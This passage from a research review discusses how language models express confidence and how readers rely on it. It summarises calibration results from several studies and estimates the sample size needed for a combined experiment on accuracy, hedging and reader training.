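With factual training alone, accuracy was 59.6% and ECE was 0.404, which is the ECE readers would get by giving every answer a 100% chance of being correct. But Band and colleagues had told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer, because they wanted to study people who depend on the model. With no other information and no hedges in the paragraph, readers had little reason to give less than 100%.

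The trained model often stated its confidence as a percentage, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence", and a reader can make a calibrated prediction by copying that figure. The evaluation shows that the paragraphs contained usable information about their own reliability, and that people could extract it when told to. It doesn't show whether people would notice the figure while reading for their own purposes, or what they would do in response. The researchers suggest studying how readers interpret vaguer wording.

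The tests on other subjects used only simulated readers. ECE was 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones, compared with 0.439 and 0.620 for the model trained only on factual answers. On biographies, where the researchers checked each claim, ECE was 0.266 compared with 0.601. The method still helped a great deal, but the confidence it produced was much less reliable on these subjects than on trivia.

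### Newer tests, with and without people

A successor, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), tests five newer open models and uses three language models in place of human readers to estimate how confident the answers sound. Its researchers checked these judges against human ratings of wording. That is a good check on how confident a sentence sounds to people, but not on whether they accept the answer, since a reader can recognize doubt and still accept it.

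Poelitz and colleagues come closer to following uncertainty from model to reader. Before showing people recorded turns of their puzzle game, they measured how well the AI's confidence predicted its errors. Its token probabilities gave no useful warning, averaging 97% although only 53% of its choices were right. Asking it separately for a probability for each piece gave a better estimate, with an AUROC of 0.65.

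By that estimate, the AI became more uncertain as instructions became vaguer and errors rose from 0% to 77%. Its uncertainty hardly changed when the available pieces included similar-looking alternatives, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. Hedges based on this estimate would therefore warn people about vague instructions but not about similar-looking pieces. The models also left most of their uncertainty unexpressed. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. The poor results of the self-hedging condition, described earlier, thus began with the model's estimate, before readers saw any hedges.

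Other recent experiments suggest that confidence information can add little even when it is accurate enough to use. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles were right 24.6% of the time when working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time when shown an AI's prediction. Adding the AI's probabilities, an explanation or a heatmap made no detectable difference to their accuracy. People agreed with correct predictions much more often than they found the right answer when the prediction was wrong. As in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, someone who doubts the AI on a task this hard has little else to rely on.

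*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the AI's certainty affected people's confidence in their own decisions more than whether its advice was right. On a seven-point scale, high certainty raised their confidence by about 0.25 points on average, while correct advice raised it by about 0.14. Both effects were small, and explanations made no difference to their confidence.

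### Varying all three at once

Researchers have measured several interactions between model and reader. Steyvers and colleagues studied how a model's wording relates to what readers believe, and Rathi and colleagues studied how it relates to whether readers rely on the model. The LACIE experiment counted how often readers accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, before and after the same model was trained. Rechkemmer and Yin studied how the accuracy readers observe relates to their acceptance of a model's answers, and Li and Steyvers studied how readers learn from feedback.

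None of these experiments varies accuracy, hedging and readers' training together. The comparison of languages comes closest, because GPT-4o's accuracy, its wording and readers' habits all differed by language. But the researchers didn't control those differences, and they measured the model and the readers on different questions.

A direct test would need eight groups, one for each combination of a more or less accurate model, better or worse hedging, and trained or untrained readers. It would have to record how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. It would also have to let them look things up, since hedges may improve decisions only when readers can do so. The test should last long enough for readers to notice how accurate their model is, because they may stop checking as the model improves.

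Such an experiment would have to be large. In the earlier example, stricter reading lowers acceptance of errors by 6 percentage points with the original hedging (from 82% to 76%) and by 18 points with the better hedging (from 66% to 48%). Researchers would need about 440 wrong answers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every reader saw 40 answers, that would take 55 readers per group with a model that is wrong 20% of the time, or 220 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. The experiment would actually need more readers than this, because one person's responses tend to resemble each other.

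This helps explain why so many experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time. But experiments with added errors can't show how readers behave when mistakes are rare, which is the open question here.
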